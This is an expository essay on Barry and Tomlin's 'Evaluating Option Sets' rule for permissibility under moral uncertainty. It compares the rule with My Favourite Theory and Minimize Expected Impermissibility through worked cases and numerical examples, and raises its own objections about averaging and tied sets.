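# Barry and Tomlin on what is permissible under moral uncertainty: evaluating option sets

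## What may you do when you are unsure which moral theory is true?

In *Moral uncertainty and permissibility* (2016), Christian Barry and Patrick Tomlin ask what a person may do when she is unsure which moral principles are correct. They answer that she should compare whole groups of options that she might be free to choose from, rather than judge her options one at a time. She should find the group that does best in light of all the moral theories she takes seriously and treat every option in it as permissible. They call such a group an option set, and their rule Evaluating Option Sets.

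Philosophers call this kind of doubt moral uncertainty, and it is different from doubt about the facts. Barry and Tomlin give the example of Sue, who is choosing a school for her son. She can pay for a very good private school, or she can send him to a passable state school and donate the fees to charities that fight global poverty. Sue might know exactly what the money would achieve in each case and still not know whether choosing the private school is permissible, because she does not know how much she owes to strangers. She cannot put the question aside, because her son will go to one school or the other, and if she picks the private one she acts as though it were permissible.

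Catholic theologians were already arguing over this question in the seventeenth century, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* recounts. Jansenists held that one must avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Recent philosophers gave the topic little sustained attention until Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* came out in 2000, and Barry and Tomlin develop much of their view in reply to Lockhart.

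Modern discussions describe the agent's doubt with credences. A credence is a number from 0 to 1 for how probable someone thinks a claim is, here the claim that a given moral theory is true. Someone torn evenly between two theories has a credence of 0.5 in each. Barry and Tomlin take these numbers as given. They suppose that Sue has thought the matter through and is still in doubt, and that she knows every relevant empirical fact, so her only doubt is moral.

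### What is best and what is permissible

In a case Barry and Tomlin call Pregnancy, Sue must decide whether to end an unwanted pregnancy. She could ask what would be morally best given her moral uncertainty, or she could ask which options she may choose from. Barry and Tomlin deal only with the second question, permissibility, because acting wrongly is more serious than merely falling short of the best and attracts a special kind of blame.

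On some moral theories, the two questions have the same answer. A simple consequentialist, for example, thinks that any act that doesn't bring about the best consequences is wrong. But many theories allow for supererogatory acts, which are morally better than some permissible alternative but not required. A rule for moral uncertainty that treats the two questions as one therefore favours one family of theories before taking Sue's credences into account. Barry and Tomlin find this fault in Lockhart, who argues against the idea of supererogation and then treats rightness and bestness as one topic. They allow that Lockhart's arguments may be good, but a rule meant for anybody with some credence in supererogation cannot start by assuming that no acts are supererogatory.

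Permissibility also has two senses. An option is objectively permissible if the correct moral theory permits it. It is moral-belief-relative permissible if the agent may choose it given her own credences in moral theories. Barry and Tomlin model this second term on Derek Parfit's distinction between what one ought to do given the facts, given one's evidence and given one's beliefs. An agent's moral beliefs may be false, and she may even be to blame for holding some of them, but she has to decide using the beliefs she has.

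This affects how one can object to a rule. Suppose a rule for moral uncertainty forbids Sue to have an abortion. Barry and Tomlin's test is whether that verdict is plausible for someone with exactly Sue's beliefs. Even if abortion is in fact permissible, that is no objection to the rule. Readers need to apply the same test to all their counterexamples.

### Is the "ought" a moral one?

Philosophers disagree about what kind of mistake a person makes by ignoring her own moral doubts. Barry and Tomlin think it is a moral mistake. In their example, George and Fred perform the same objectively impermissible act, but George knows that it is wrong, while Fred reasonably has no idea. Both do wrong, but George seems to commit a further moral wrong by doing what he knows to be wrong. He still seems to make a moral error if he only strongly suspects that the act is wrong and has many other options.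 One could reply that Fred has an excuse and George lacks one. Barry and Tomlin concede that this may be right, and say that their paper would then be an account of when moral uncertainty excuses wrongdoing.

The main alternative, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) develop in *Moral Uncertainty*, is to treat the "ought" as one of rationality. They imagine a conscientious agent who prefers doing right to doing wrong and cares more about avoiding serious wrongs than minor ones. Ordinary decision theory then determines what it is rational for her to do, given those preferences and her credences. The two readings differ about people who are indifferent to morality. If George is indifferent, running a moral risk need not be irrational for him, though on Barry and Tomlin's view he still does something morally wrong. Barry and Tomlin doubt that the choice of reading matters much for their own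 rule, which a reader could accept on either.

Barry and Tomlin admit that anyone who denies that there is any such "ought" will reject their view. Hedden comes close to denying it in *Does MITE Make Right?*, which accepts that what one ought to do can depend on one's beliefs about non-moral facts, but tentatively suggests that an "ought" that is also sensitive to moral uncertainty has no important role in moral theory. Brian Weatherson reaches a similar conclusion by considering motives. Suppose Martha thinks that eating meat is probably permissible but may be seriously wrong, and turns down a steak for that reason. Weatherson argues that she cannot be doing it for the cow, whose interests she does not value, so she must care about morality as such, which looks like a fetish. Sepielli (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, replies that Martha's partial belief that the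 cow matters can motivate her directly, much as a person who thinks a shop might be open can sensibly drive there. This reply seems right about motives, but it does not prove that the disputed "ought" exists. Barry and Tomlin rely mostly on the reader's reaction to George to show that it does.

### Acting on the likeliest theory

The simplest rule for an uncertain agent is to act on the theory she finds most likely. Lockhart named this rule My Favourite Theory. In Gustafsson's formulation, from *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022), the rule permits an option if some theory permits it and the agent has no greater credence in any other theory. Many people seem to live this way, calling themselves Kantians or utilitarians and trying to act accordingly.

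Barry and Tomlin test My Favourite Theory on a case called Pregnancy. Sue is 51% confident that abortion is permissible, but she accepts that if it is wrong, it is akin to murder. She is sure that carrying the foetus to term is permissible. Under My Favourite Theory she may have the abortion, and her 49% credence that she would be doing something terrible makes no difference. Barry and Tomlin find this highly implausible. People would not ordinarily do something with a 49% chance of being akin to murder, or even a 20% chance, unless their other options were also morally dreadful. Barry and Tomlin ask why it should matter that the uncertainty is about morality rather than the facts. Weatherson would answer that it matters a great deal, so the argument will not persuade him. It has more force against someone who agrees that moral doubt should guide action but still wants to follow a single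 theory.

Such a person can reply that comparing how much is at stake on different moral theories requires a common scale, which the theories do not provide. Gustafsson once defended My Favourite Theory partly because it needs no such comparisons, and still thinks the usual objection about unequal stakes is weak for this reason. Gustafsson gave up the theory because of a problem about choices over time.

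Suppose an agent is split evenly between two theories and is about to read an argument that will raise her credence in one of them to 60%, but she does not know which. Afterwards she will choose between a risky option, worth 5 on the theory she then favours and 1 on the other, and a safe option worth 4 on both. Under My Favourite Theory, she takes the risky option whichever theory the argument favours. If the first theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will favour it, so her plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, compared with 4 for the safe option. The calculation is the same if the second theory is true. Her plan is therefore worse than taking the safe option on both theories. Since each calculation uses only one theory's values, her defence about exchange rates between theories does not help her.

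Barry and Tomlin describe a more refined rule for choosing a theory, Sophisticated Theory Selection, which is inspired by Ross's *Rejecting ethical deflationism* (2006). Ross asks which theory to "accept", meaning to use as a guide to action, and holds that there is reason to prefer probable theories and also to prefer theories on which the options differ more in value. Under Barry and Tomlin's rule, the stakes on a theory are the value of its best option minus the average value of all the options. The agent multiplies the stakes by their credence in the theory, and acts on the theory with the highest product. Barry and Tomlin note that this is not quite Ross's own view, since Ross does not single out permissibility and allows that one may accept a theory to some degree.

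The refinement does help in Pregnancy. On the theory that permits both options, nothing is at stake as far as permissibility goes. On the strict theory, carrying to term might score 0 and abortion −100. The average is then −50, the gap between best and average is 50, and 49% of that gap is 24.5. Sue therefore follows the strict theory and does not have the abortion, which is the verdict Barry and Tomlin want.

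### Emergency

Barry and Tomlin still reject the refined rule because of a case they call Emergency. Ten people are drowning, and Sue has three options. Option A is to kill a bystander, which would save all ten. Option B is to harm the bystander mildly, which would save eight. Option C is to leave the bystander alone and let the ten drown.

Sue is unsure between two theories. Theory 1 is a form of consequentialism, on which she must kill the one to save the ten. Saving only eight is wrong on this theory, though much less wrong than saving nobody. Theory 2 gives significant weight to the difference between doing harm and allowing it, and between intending harm and foreseeing it. On this theory she must leave the bystander alone. Harming the bystander mildly is a lesser wrong, and killing the bystander is a very serious one. Barry and Tomlin give each option a wrongfulness score on each theory,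 which is 0 if the theory permits the option and negative if the theory forbids it, with worse wrongs further below 0. Sue has a credence of 51% in Theory 1 and 49% in Theory 2. An option's expected score is the sum of its scores on the two theories, each multiplied by her credence in that theory. For Option A that is 0.51 × 0 + 0.49 × (−20) = −9.8.

| Option | Theory 1 (51%) | Theory 2 (49%) | Expected score |
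|---|---|---|---|
| A: kill one, save ten | 0 | −20 | −9.8 |
| B: mildly harm one, save eight | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| C: do nothing | −20 | 0 | −10.2 |

Under My Favourite Theory, Sue acts on Theory 1 and kills the bystander. The refined rule gives the same result. The average score on each theory is about −7.3, so the stakes are equal and she follows Theory 1 because she has slightly higher credence in it. Under both rules, she does something she thinks is almost as likely as not to be a grave wrong, when she could have done something that is only a minor wrong on both theories. Barry and Tomlin think she ought to choose B.

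Theory 1 permits only A and Theory 2 permits only C, so an agent who picks one theory and does what it permits will never choose B, however she picks the theory. Sue has to use all the theories together to work out which options are permissible. She could, for instance, follow the rule Minimize Expected Impermissibility and choose the option with the best expected score. B easily has the best score, and this remains true until her credence in one of the theories exceeds 90%.

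The numbers are open to the objection that theories may not share a scale, so −20 on Theory 1 may not mean the same as −20 on Theory 2. Barry and Tomlin assume for the sake of argument that such comparisons are possible, but add that their point holds without them. If every theory ranks the same option second, and ranks the other theories' top options very low, theory selection would rule out the one option that ranks high on all of them. This is persuasive when there are many theories. It is less so with Sue's two theories and three options, because the rankings alone leave open that B is almost as bad as killing on Theory 2 and almost as bad as letting ten people drown on Theory 1. Gambling on one theory would then look less foolish. Emergency seems to require at least the rough judgement that B is a minor wrong on both theories.

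The verdict is also odd because Sue is certain that B is impermissible, and yet B is what she ought to do. Barry and Tomlin answer that she should regard B as objectively impermissible and as moral-belief-relative permissible, which are different properties. Doubt about plain facts has the same effect. In a well-known example from Frank Jackson, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, a doctor called Jill can give her patient a drug that will very probably relieve his skin complaint without curing it. Of two other drugs, one would cure him and one would kill him, and she cannot tell which is which. Jill ought to prescribe the first drug, even though she is certain that it is not the best one.

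MacAskill and colleagues carry the example over to morality. A doctor called Susan has one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a human and a chimpanzee. Giving it all to the human would bring the human to a welfare level of 50, giving it all to the chimpanzee would bring the chimpanzee to 100, and splitting it would bring each to 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts fully. Splitting the vial is slightly wrong on both views, because it falls one point short of the best result if chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and two points short if it counts fully. Giving everything to one patient risks falling 50 points short, so she ought to split it. Deciding this gives her no reason to lower her credence in either view. It would if "ought" had only one sense, because her decision would then contradict them both.

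## Cases against judging options one at a time

Emergency is a problem for theory selection and also for a cautious rule that many people would find natural. Ted Lockhart considers the principle that an uncertain agent should choose an action with the highest probability of being morally right. Barry and Tomlin restate this principle in terms of permissibility and use it to build a rule they call the Hierarchical Approach. The rule sorts options into three tiers: certainly permissible, possibly permissible and certainly impermissible. The agent must choose from the highest tier that contains any options.

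The Hierarchical Approach rules out options one knows to be wrong, and ranks options that are certainly permissible above those that only might be. In Emergency, this seemingly obvious procedure requires Sue either to kill the bystander or to let ten people drown, because each might be permissible. It rules out mildly harming the bystander because she knows it is wrong, though only slightly.

Minimize Expected Impermissibility (MEI) avoids this mistake by counting how wrong an option would be as well as how likely it is to be wrong. Suppose two options each have a 50% chance of being permissible, but if they are wrong, the first is akin to murder and the second to breaking a promise. MEI permits only the second. MEI doesn't count how admirable an option is, so if two options are certainly permissible and one is more praiseworthy, it permits both. Barry and Tomlin think a rule about permissibility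 should do this.

MEI therefore drops the Hierarchical Approach's ranking of possibly permissible options above certainly impermissible ones. It still ranks certainly permissible options above all others, because an option that every theory permits has an expected score of 0, the highest possible. An option's expected score is below 0 if the agent has any credence in a theory that forbids it. Even a 0.1% credence in a theory on which an act scores −1 gives the act an expected score of −0.001, which ranks it below any certainly permissible option.

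Kaczmarek and Lloyd, in *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, discuss much the same rule under the name Minimise Expected Wrongfulness. They point out that it never forbids an option the agent is certain is permissible, which seems right. Barry and Tomlin object that whenever there is such an option, MEI forbids all the others.

### Giving

In a case called Giving, Sue already has a fairly good standard of living and has just received $30,000. She is 99% confident that she may use the money as she likes, and that giving it to the poor is optional, though it might be admirable. But she has read the philosopher Peter Singer, who argues that people do wrong when they spend their surplus on things like holidays and fine dining, and she now has a 1% credence that she must give away the whole sum. She thinks that even if Singer is right, keeping the money would be only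 a minor wrong.

Barry and Tomlin call this a nesting case, because the laxer theory permits everything the stricter theory permits and more. Giving away all $30,000 is the only option that both theories permit, so the Hierarchical Approach and MEI both require it. In nesting cases, both rules require the agent to follow the strictest theory in which she has any credence, even if that credence is tiny and the wrong would be slight. MEI gives no weight here to the agent's 99% credence that she may keep the money, just as My Favourite Theory gave no weight to Sue's 49% credence in Pregnancy.

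The verdict is implausible for someone with Sue's beliefs. It is also oddly sensitive to the difference between a tiny credence and none. Under MEI, she could keep every dollar if she dismissed Singer's view entirely, but would have to give every dollar away if she thought it had a one-in-a-million chance of being true. Barry and Tomlin think it more reasonable that she must give some of the money, because of her credence in Singer's view, and may do as she likes with the rest.

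Lockhart sees the difficulty and replies that Giving is not really a nesting case. He suggests that people who doubt Singer have some credence in theories on which giving everything away is wrong, because people have duties to themselves and those close to them. Singer's theory would then require what these theories forbid and forbid what they permit. Barry and Tomlin call this a cross-condemning case, and Emergency is another example. No option would be certainly permissible, so applying MEI would require weighing the possible wrongs against each other.

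Barry and Tomlin answer that many people have no credence in any theory that forbids giving all the money away, and a rule for uncertain agents has to work for them too. They add that Lockhart's reply would not help Sue much even if she had some credence in such a theory. She was comfortable before the money arrived, so a theory that requires her to put her family first would surely still let her give most of it away. Suppose it forbids her to give more than $28,000. She would then have to choose between giving $28,000, which is slightly wrong on Singer's view, and giving more, which is wrong on the other theory. She would still have to give away nearly all the money because of a theory she thinks is almost certainly false.

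### The hospital visit

In another case, which Barry and Tomlin call Suicide, Sue can visit a friend or a lonely stranger in hospital. On one theory it would be a minor wrong to visit only the friend, and on the other it would be a minor wrong to visit only the stranger. Both theories also permit her to end her own life, because both give central importance to a person's control over how her life ends. Suicide is therefore the only option that both theories permit, so the Hierarchical Approach and MEI both require it. No acceptable rule could require Sue to end her life, and here the requirement follows from her belief that the decision should be her own.

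Barry and Tomlin call this a Venn case, because the sets of options that the two theories permit overlap but neither contains the other. A Venn case need not involve such an extreme option. Suppose a manager has to lay off one of two employees and is unsure whether to go by seniority or by need. Laying off either employee is a minor wrong on one of the two theories. Both theories permit her to resign instead, because they leave people free to choose their own careers. Both rules therefore require her to resign.

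In Giving, Sue has to do something that she thinks might be objectively required, whereas in the hospital case she has to do something that she is certain is not. Barry and Tomlin find this requirement counterintuitive but do not think it refutes a rule by itself, since they hold that Sue ought to harm the bystander in Emergency even though she is sure that doing so is impermissible. But in Emergency the scores reflect her reluctance to harm the bystander, because that option scores below 0 on both theories. In the hospital case, suicide scores 0 on both theories. Her objection is to having to do it, and a rule that scores only single options cannot account for that objection.

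One could reply, in the spirit of Lockhart, that hardly anyone is completely certain that suicide is permissible. If Sue had even a small credence that it is gravely wrong, MEI might no longer require it. MEI would then reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, because the verdict would depend on her doubt that suicide is permissible, and MEI would still give no weight to her conviction that the choice is hers.

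### Where caution looks right

Lockhart uses the example of abortion to argue that certainly permissible options take priority. People disagree about whether abortion is permissible, but almost everyone accepts that a woman may carry her pregnancy to term. MacAskill notes in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (2019) that people sometimes argue for vegetarianism in the same way, on the grounds that it is certainly permissible and eating meat may not be.

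Giving priority to certainly permissible options yields the verdict in Pregnancy that Barry and Tomlin themselves accept. They say caution looks right there because Sue has only two options, so she cannot compromise, and because the wrong she risks is extremely serious. In Giving, she could donate any amount between nothing and $30,000, and the wrong she risks is minor. One can therefore agree that she should be cautious in Pregnancy without accepting that certainly permissible options always come first.

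In a variation on Pregnancy, Barry and Tomlin's *Moral Uncertainty and the Criminal Law* describes a woman, Jane, who has only a 0.1% credence in a theory on which abortion is akin to killing a toddler. She is otherwise certain that it is permissible. MEI still forbids her to have an abortion, just as it would if her credence were 40%. Some readers will think even a 0.1% chance of something so terrible is too high, but they would need a different argument to show that a 1% chance of a minor wrong is also too high.

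The same chapter compares moral risk with ordinary risk. If Jane thinks there is a 40% chance that a child is in her empty swimming pool, she should take that into account before she fills it. The comparison supports taking moral risk seriously, but not giving absolute priority to the safest option. People accept very small risks of killing someone for everyday benefits, such as when they drive to work. MEI does not allow such trades, because no benefit to the agent can raise an option's score above 0.

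### Being free to give and having to give

The priority of the certainly permissible is attractive because following it seems to involve no loss according to any theory. Both theories permit Sue to give away all her money, but one forbids her to keep any of it. Tarsney defends a similar dominance argument in *Rejecting Supererogationism*.

Barry and Tomlin reply that being free to give $30,000 is different from having to give it. On the theory that Sue thinks is almost certainly true, giving nothing and giving everything are equally permissible. But on the same theory, it can matter a great deal whether her option set lets her give any amount she likes or requires her to give the whole sum. MEI misses this difference because it is based only on which acts each theory permits.

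Concern about option sets is common in non-consequentialist ethics. Philosophers who call a moral theory too demanding are usually objecting to how few options it leaves people. Frances Kamm, for example, connects the freedom to do less than the best with the idea that people are ends in themselves and do not exist only to produce good results. Barry and Tomlin stress that the worry is about morality itself and would remain even if nobody interfered with anyone else's choices.

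A consequentialist has no such worry. If her theory permits several options, that is only because they do equally well, and she loses nothing of moral importance if she has to take a particular one. Barry and Tomlin suspect that writers on moral uncertainty overlooked option sets because they often adopt a broadly consequentialist outlook. They allow that MEI may be the best rule for someone torn between two consequentialist theories that place no value on having a range of options.

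Suppose Sue has a neighbour who has also received $30,000 and has the same 1% credence in Singer's view. The neighbour is otherwise a consequentialist, and thinks she would do equal good whatever amount she gave. Each option gets the same score for both women, so MEI has the same implications for both. Yet a requirement to give everything conflicts with something Sue thinks morally important, but not with anything in her neighbour's main theory.

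This comparison gives more direct support for scoring option sets than Giving or the hospital case does. A rule that scores single options but ignores very small expected wrongs could deal with those cases, allowing Sue to keep at least some of her money and visit either patient. But it would still treat Sue and her neighbour alike, because it would use the same scores as MEI.

A defender of MEI could object that the laxer theory is about objective permissibility, so if it is true, Sue is still objectively free to keep her money, even if she may not keep it given her doubts. Barry and Tomlin's moral reading of the "ought" suggests an answer. If keeping the money would be a moral mistake, Sue's objective permission to keep it gives her little real freedom. Kaczmarek and Lloyd similarly write that taking away nearly all of a person's latitude whenever she has moral doubts arguably diminishes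 her moral status. The answer is weaker if the "ought" is one of rationality, because keeping the money would then be unwise by her own standards but not a further moral wrong. The choice between the two readings may therefore matter more to the argument than Barry and Tomlin suggest.

### Does this count demandingness twice?

Sue probably has so much credence in the laxer moral theory partly because she dislikes demanding ones. A rule that also gives restrictive option sets a lower score seems to count the same concern twice.

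Barry and Tomlin answer with an analogy. Two professors are choosing who should get a prize. Professor 1 nominates a student, A. Professor 2 was impressed by a group project by A, B and C and wants them to share the prize. He thinks none of them deserves it alone and would rather give no prize than give it to just one. Suppose each professor can only submit a list of names, and the prize committee treats each name as a separate recommendation. A is on both lists, so the committee gives A the prize, which is a result Professor 2 wanted to avoid. Under MEI, a theory likewise contributes only a list of separately scored options, so Sue's concern about demandingness may help explain what is on the list but cannot affect how the rule uses it.

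The analogy shows that a list can leave out an important concern, but not how much weight that concern should get. Professor 2 would rather cancel the prize than see A win it alone, but Sue's objection to having to give away all her money might be much milder.

MEI itself also lets a single concern play two roles. A person's horror at killing may partly explain her credence in a strict theory of abortion and may also be reflected in how badly abortion scores on that theory. This is not double counting, because her credence measures how likely the theory is to be true, and the score measures how bad the act would be if it were. Demandingness can likewise make a theory more or less believable and determine how bad it would be, if a given theory is true, for morality to leave Sue with only one option.

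## How option sets are scored, and where the scoring breaks

When Sue receives her $30,000, her options are all the sums she could give away, and an option set is any group of these options. "Any sum at all" is one option set, "at least $5,000" is another, and "exactly $30,000" is a third. If a set has only one option, she must do it.

Barry and Tomlin state their rule, Evaluating Option Sets, in five principles:

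1. Look for a set of permissible options, which may turn out to have only one member.
2. Consider every possible set, including sets that no moral theory recommends.
3. Score each set from within each theory, in two ways: (a) by how wrongful its members are, and (b) as a whole. Under (b), each theory gives its own preferred set the highest score, a perfect 0.
4. Combine the two scores, for instance by adding them. Multiply the result by the credence in the theory, and add up the results for all the theories.
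5. The set with the highest total wins, and the agent may choose any option in it.

As a formula:

**Score of a set = the sum, over all theories, of credence × (average wrongfulness score of the set's members + the theory's score for the set as a whole)**

The last term is new. In their later chapter on criminal law, Barry and Tomlin describe it as a layer of scrutiny added to the usual calculation of expected moral value. They think it is sometimes worth accepting a small risk of doing wrong to have a better set of options. They call their proposal an "approach" rather than a theory because others might carry out principles 3 and 4 differently.

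### Why take an average?

Barry and Tomlin think it would be a mistake to score a set by adding up its members' scores. Imagine one set of a thousand options, each a minor wrong scored at −1, and another set whose only member is a terrible wrong scored at −1,000. Both sets add up to −1,000. But a person can do only one of the things in a set, so she would commit one minor wrong if she chose from the first set and a terrible one if she chose from the second. The averages, −1 and −1,000, reflect this difference.

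This is a good argument against adding, but it does not show that averaging is right. Economists have studied a similar question. In *Ranking Sets of Objects*, Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) explain that how to rank a set depends on how one of its members gets picked. If the member is picked by chance, anyone who maximises expected utility will rank a set with a good and a bad member between the two, while a very pessimistic person would rank the set by its worst member. If the person picks the member herself and cares only about what she ends up with, the set is as good as its best member.

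Averaging fits the case in which an option is picked at random. Gravel, Marchant and Sen, in *Ranking Completely Uncertain Decisions by the Uniform Expected Utility Criterion*, show that one can think of rules of this kind as giving every member of a set an equal probability. Barry and Tomlin weight the options equally because all those in the winning set will be equally permissible, so Sue should regard them as equally choiceworthy. But she will not pick at random; her choice will depend on what she wants, and in Pregnancy her own interests favour the abortion.

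### A worked example

Barry and Tomlin illustrate their rule with three options, A, B and C, and an agent who has 40% credence in Theory 1 and 60% in Theory 2. Theory 1 is consequentialist and permits only A. It scores B at −1 and C at −20. Having a range of options has no value under Theory 1, so every set scores 0 as a set. Theory 2 permits all three options, but having a range of options also has value under it, so (ABC) scores 0, (AB) scores −2 and (A) scores −10.

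| Option set | Theory 1 (40%): average of members | Theory 2 (60%): score as a set | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) | 0 | −10 | −6 |
| (AB) | −0.5 | −2 | −1.4 |
| (ABC) | −7 | 0 | −2.8 |

(AB) scores highest, so the agent may choose either A or B. MEI would permit only A, the one option that both theories permit. Barry and Tomlin do not score the other four sets, but none is a serious rival. Theory 1 alone lowers the scores of (AC), (BC) and (C) to −4 or less, and (B) is presumably as restrictive as (A) but contains a worse option.

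(AB) scores higher than (A) and (ABC) whenever the credence in Theory 1 is between about 24% and 94%, a range Barry and Tomlin do not calculate. If p is that credence, (A) scores −10(1 − p), (AB) scores −0.5p − 2(1 − p), and (ABC) scores −7p.

The result is more sensitive to how Theory 2 scores the sets. Losing C lowers the score by 2 points, and losing B as well lowers it by another 8, so the penalty grows faster than the number of lost options. If each lost option lowered the score by 5 points instead, (AB) would score −3.2 and (ABC) would have the highest score, −2.8. The agent would then be free to choose C, even though she thinks there is a 40% chance that it is seriously wrong.

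### Must Sue give anything?

In the Giving case, Barry and Tomlin conclude that Sue, who has 1% credence in Singer's view, must give some of the money and may do as she likes with the rest. They do not work out the scores, but a simple model, which is not theirs, shows what this claim requires.

Suppose that each candidate set requires Sue to give at least some fraction m of the money and lets her give more if she likes. On Singer's theory, suppose that the wrong is proportional to what she keeps, reaching −W if she keeps everything, and that the range of options has no value in itself. If she must give at least m, the share she may keep runs evenly from 0 to 1 − m, so the average wrongfulness score is −W(1 − m)/2. On the laxer theory, suppose that the penalty for having to give is proportional to m and reaches −K when she must give everything. Then:

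**Score = −0.01 × W(1 − m)/2 − 0.99 × Km**

As m increases, the score changes at a constant rate of 0.005W − 0.99K. If the rate is positive, the best minimum is everything, and if it is negative, the best minimum is nothing. An intermediate minimum can at best tie with these, and only when the rate is zero. Sue would have to give something only if keeping all the money were at least 198 times as bad on Singer's theory as having to give it all away is on the laxer theory. Sue thinks that keeping it would be a minor wrong, so she would be free to keep every dollar.

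The best minimum can fall in between if the penalty grows faster than the required gift. This is a natural assumption, because having to give away the first $1,000 of a windfall hardly burdens Sue, while having to give away the last $1,000 as well leaves her no choice. If the penalty is Km², the best minimum is m = W/(396K), up to a maximum of 1. If W and K are equal, Sue must give about $76. For the minimum to reach $3,000, W would have to be about 40 times K.

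An intermediate minimum is also possible if the penalty stays proportional but the wrong grows faster than the amount Sue keeps. If the wrong grows with the square of that amount, though, W would have to be about 150 times K before she had to give anything.

Barry and Tomlin's claim about Giving can therefore be true, but it does not follow from their five principles alone. It also depends on how quickly the penalties and wrongs grow, which the principles do not specify. A duty to give $76 might even be reasonable for someone who is 99% sure she owes nothing, but it is a much smaller compromise than "some of the money" suggests.

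### Is the rule biased against consequentialists?

A consequentialist could object that a rule about option sets assumes a controversial view of morality, on which it matters how many options people have. Barry and Tomlin answer that the range of options affects the result only if the agent has some credence in a theory that values it. If she has none, their rule selects the same options as MEI.

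Without scores for sets as a whole, a set's total is the average of its members' expected scores. An average cannot exceed the highest number in it, so no set can score higher than the option with the best expected score, and adding a worse option to that one lowers the total. In Emergency, for example, mildly harming the bystander scores −2 alone, but a set that also contains killing the bystander scores −5.9. If several options tie for best, every set containing only those options also ties. The rule then matches MEI as long as the agent may choose any option in a winning set.

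This answers the charge of bias, but it also means that Evaluating Option Sets, like MEI, requires Sue's consequentialist neighbour to give away all $30,000. Some readers will think that she too should be able to ignore a 1% chance of a minor wrong.

The reply also conflicts with what Barry and Tomlin say about principle 3. They stipulate that when a theory scores sets as sets, its preferred set must get the highest score, "and uniquely so", partly because the theory would otherwise have no basis for calling that set the best. But in their example, Theory 1 gives all seven sets a 0. If it had to score (A) above the others as a set, the range of options would affect the result even for a pure consequentialist, and the result might no longer match MEI's.

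One repair is to apply the stipulation to a theory's combined score, since Theory 1 does give (A) the best combined score. But this fails if a consequentialist theory permits two equally good options, because each option alone would score 0, and so would the pair. It seems simpler to apply the stipulation only to theories that value a range of options.

### Tied sets

Ties cause more trouble when some theories do value a range of options. In a case Barry and Tomlin credit to a referee, an agent has equal credence in two theories, X and Y. Both permit option D. X also permits E but scores F at −4, while Y also permits F but scores E at −4. If sets are scored only by their members, (D) scores 0, (DE) and (DF) each score −1, and (DEF) scores about −1.33.

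Suppose that (D) drops out because it is too restrictive, and that (DE) and (DF) tie for first place, ahead of (DEF). If the agent may choose between the winning sets, she can in effect choose D, E or F, even though (DEF) lost. Barry and Tomlin suggest that she should pick one of the winning sets and stick to it, but they admit that in practice this is nearly the same as having all three options. In a single choice, she can pick whichever set contains the option she wants. If she faced the same choice many times, however, sticking to (DE) would rule out F every time.

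Letting the agent choose any option from any winning set is harmless when she has credence only in consequentialist theories, but here it amounts to adopting a set that the rule has rejected. The problem also arises outside artificial cases. The hospital case has the same structure, with suicide as D and the two visits as E and F. If Sue has equal credence in the two theories, the set "visit the friend or end your life" can tie with "visit the stranger or end your life", and both can score higher than the set of all three options. The natural verdict is that she may visit either person, but the rule does not easily yield that verdict.

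### Comparing two kinds of value

Barry and Tomlin admit that Evaluating Option Sets needs more than a common scale for wrongs. An agent has to compare both the wrongfulness of options and the value of option sets across theories. Ideally, she should also be able to compare the two with each other. If she cannot, Barry and Tomlin suggest that she could keep two separate scores for each set and weigh them intuitively.

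Consequentialist theories require a further step, because they rank options by how good they are, while the rule requires a measure of how wrong they are. Barry and Tomlin think this is manageable, since even a consequentialist can say that doing no good is worse than doing some good but not enough. They add that all moral theories judge permissibility and so have a common basis for comparison, whereas two consequentialist theories may disagree about what is good. This seems too optimistic, because two theories can both imply that an act is wrong without sharing a scale for how wrong it is.

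A better point is that one person makes all the comparisons. Barry and Tomlin say in their later chapter that the agent presumably knows how much is at stake according to each of the moral reasons that make her uncertain, even if the theories themselves provide no way to compare them. Kaczmarek and Lloyd note that such comparisons often seem ordinary. For instance, people readily say that the obligation to give to the poor is much stronger if Singer is right than if he is wrong.

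Other comparisons are harder. Kaczmarek and Lloyd discuss Hedden's comparison of a theory that values total happiness with one that values average happiness. Hedden argues that any fixed exchange rate between them gives implausible results at some population sizes. Kaczmarek and Lloyd attribute this to the average-happiness theory, which they find absurd even on its own.

There is no agreed solution to the general problem of comparing value across moral theories. MacAskill and colleagues think that such comparisons are often meaningful, and that when they aren't, there is still a principled way to put the theories on the same scale. Sung, in *Supererogation, Suberogation, and Maximising Expected Choiceworthiness*, thinks that all the proposed solutions face compelling objections. Both discuss the value of options, so even a successful solution would leave open how to compare the value of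 option sets.

Rough comparisons may sometimes be enough. In the example with A, B and C, (AB) still wins if one halves or doubles all of Theory 2's scores for sets, though it loses to (ABC) if one triples them.

The number of sets to compare also grows quickly. Three options form 7 sets, ten form 1,023, and twenty form more than a million. Barry and Tomlin accept that nobody will do these calculations in an emergency. They say that all approaches to moral uncertainty face this difficulty, and that working out the correct view in theory may lead to simpler rules of thumb. But the difficulty is greater for their rule than for MEI, which requires scoring each option only once.

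### Harmless options can hide a grave wrong

Averaging causes another problem, which Barry and Tomlin do not discuss. Suppose a set contains 99 harmless options that a theory scores at 0 and one that it scores at −20. The set's average on that theory is −0.2. The agent would be free to choose the −20 option, and doing so would be as grave a wrong as it would be in a smaller set, but the option hardly affects the set's score.

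Such an option can easily get into the winning set. Suppose the agent has equal credence in this theory and a laxer one that permits all 100 options. The full set wins if the laxer theory's penalty for leaving out the dangerous option is more than 0.2. If there were only one harmless option, the average would be −10, and the penalty would have to be more than 10 for the full set to win.

The verdict in Pregnancy could change for the same reason. Suppose again that abortion scores −100 on the strict theory, in which Sue has a 49% credence. The set containing both abortion and carrying to term averages −50 on that theory, which gives a total of −24.5 after weighting by her credence. Sue must therefore carry to term unless the laxer theory's penalty for having to do so is more than about 48.

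But suppose Sue could give birth at any of 99 hospitals, and each counts as a separate option. The average for the set that includes abortion is now −1, and its total is −0.49. Abortion becomes permissible if the penalty for losing it is more than about 1. The number of hospitals available should not affect whether abortion is permissible.

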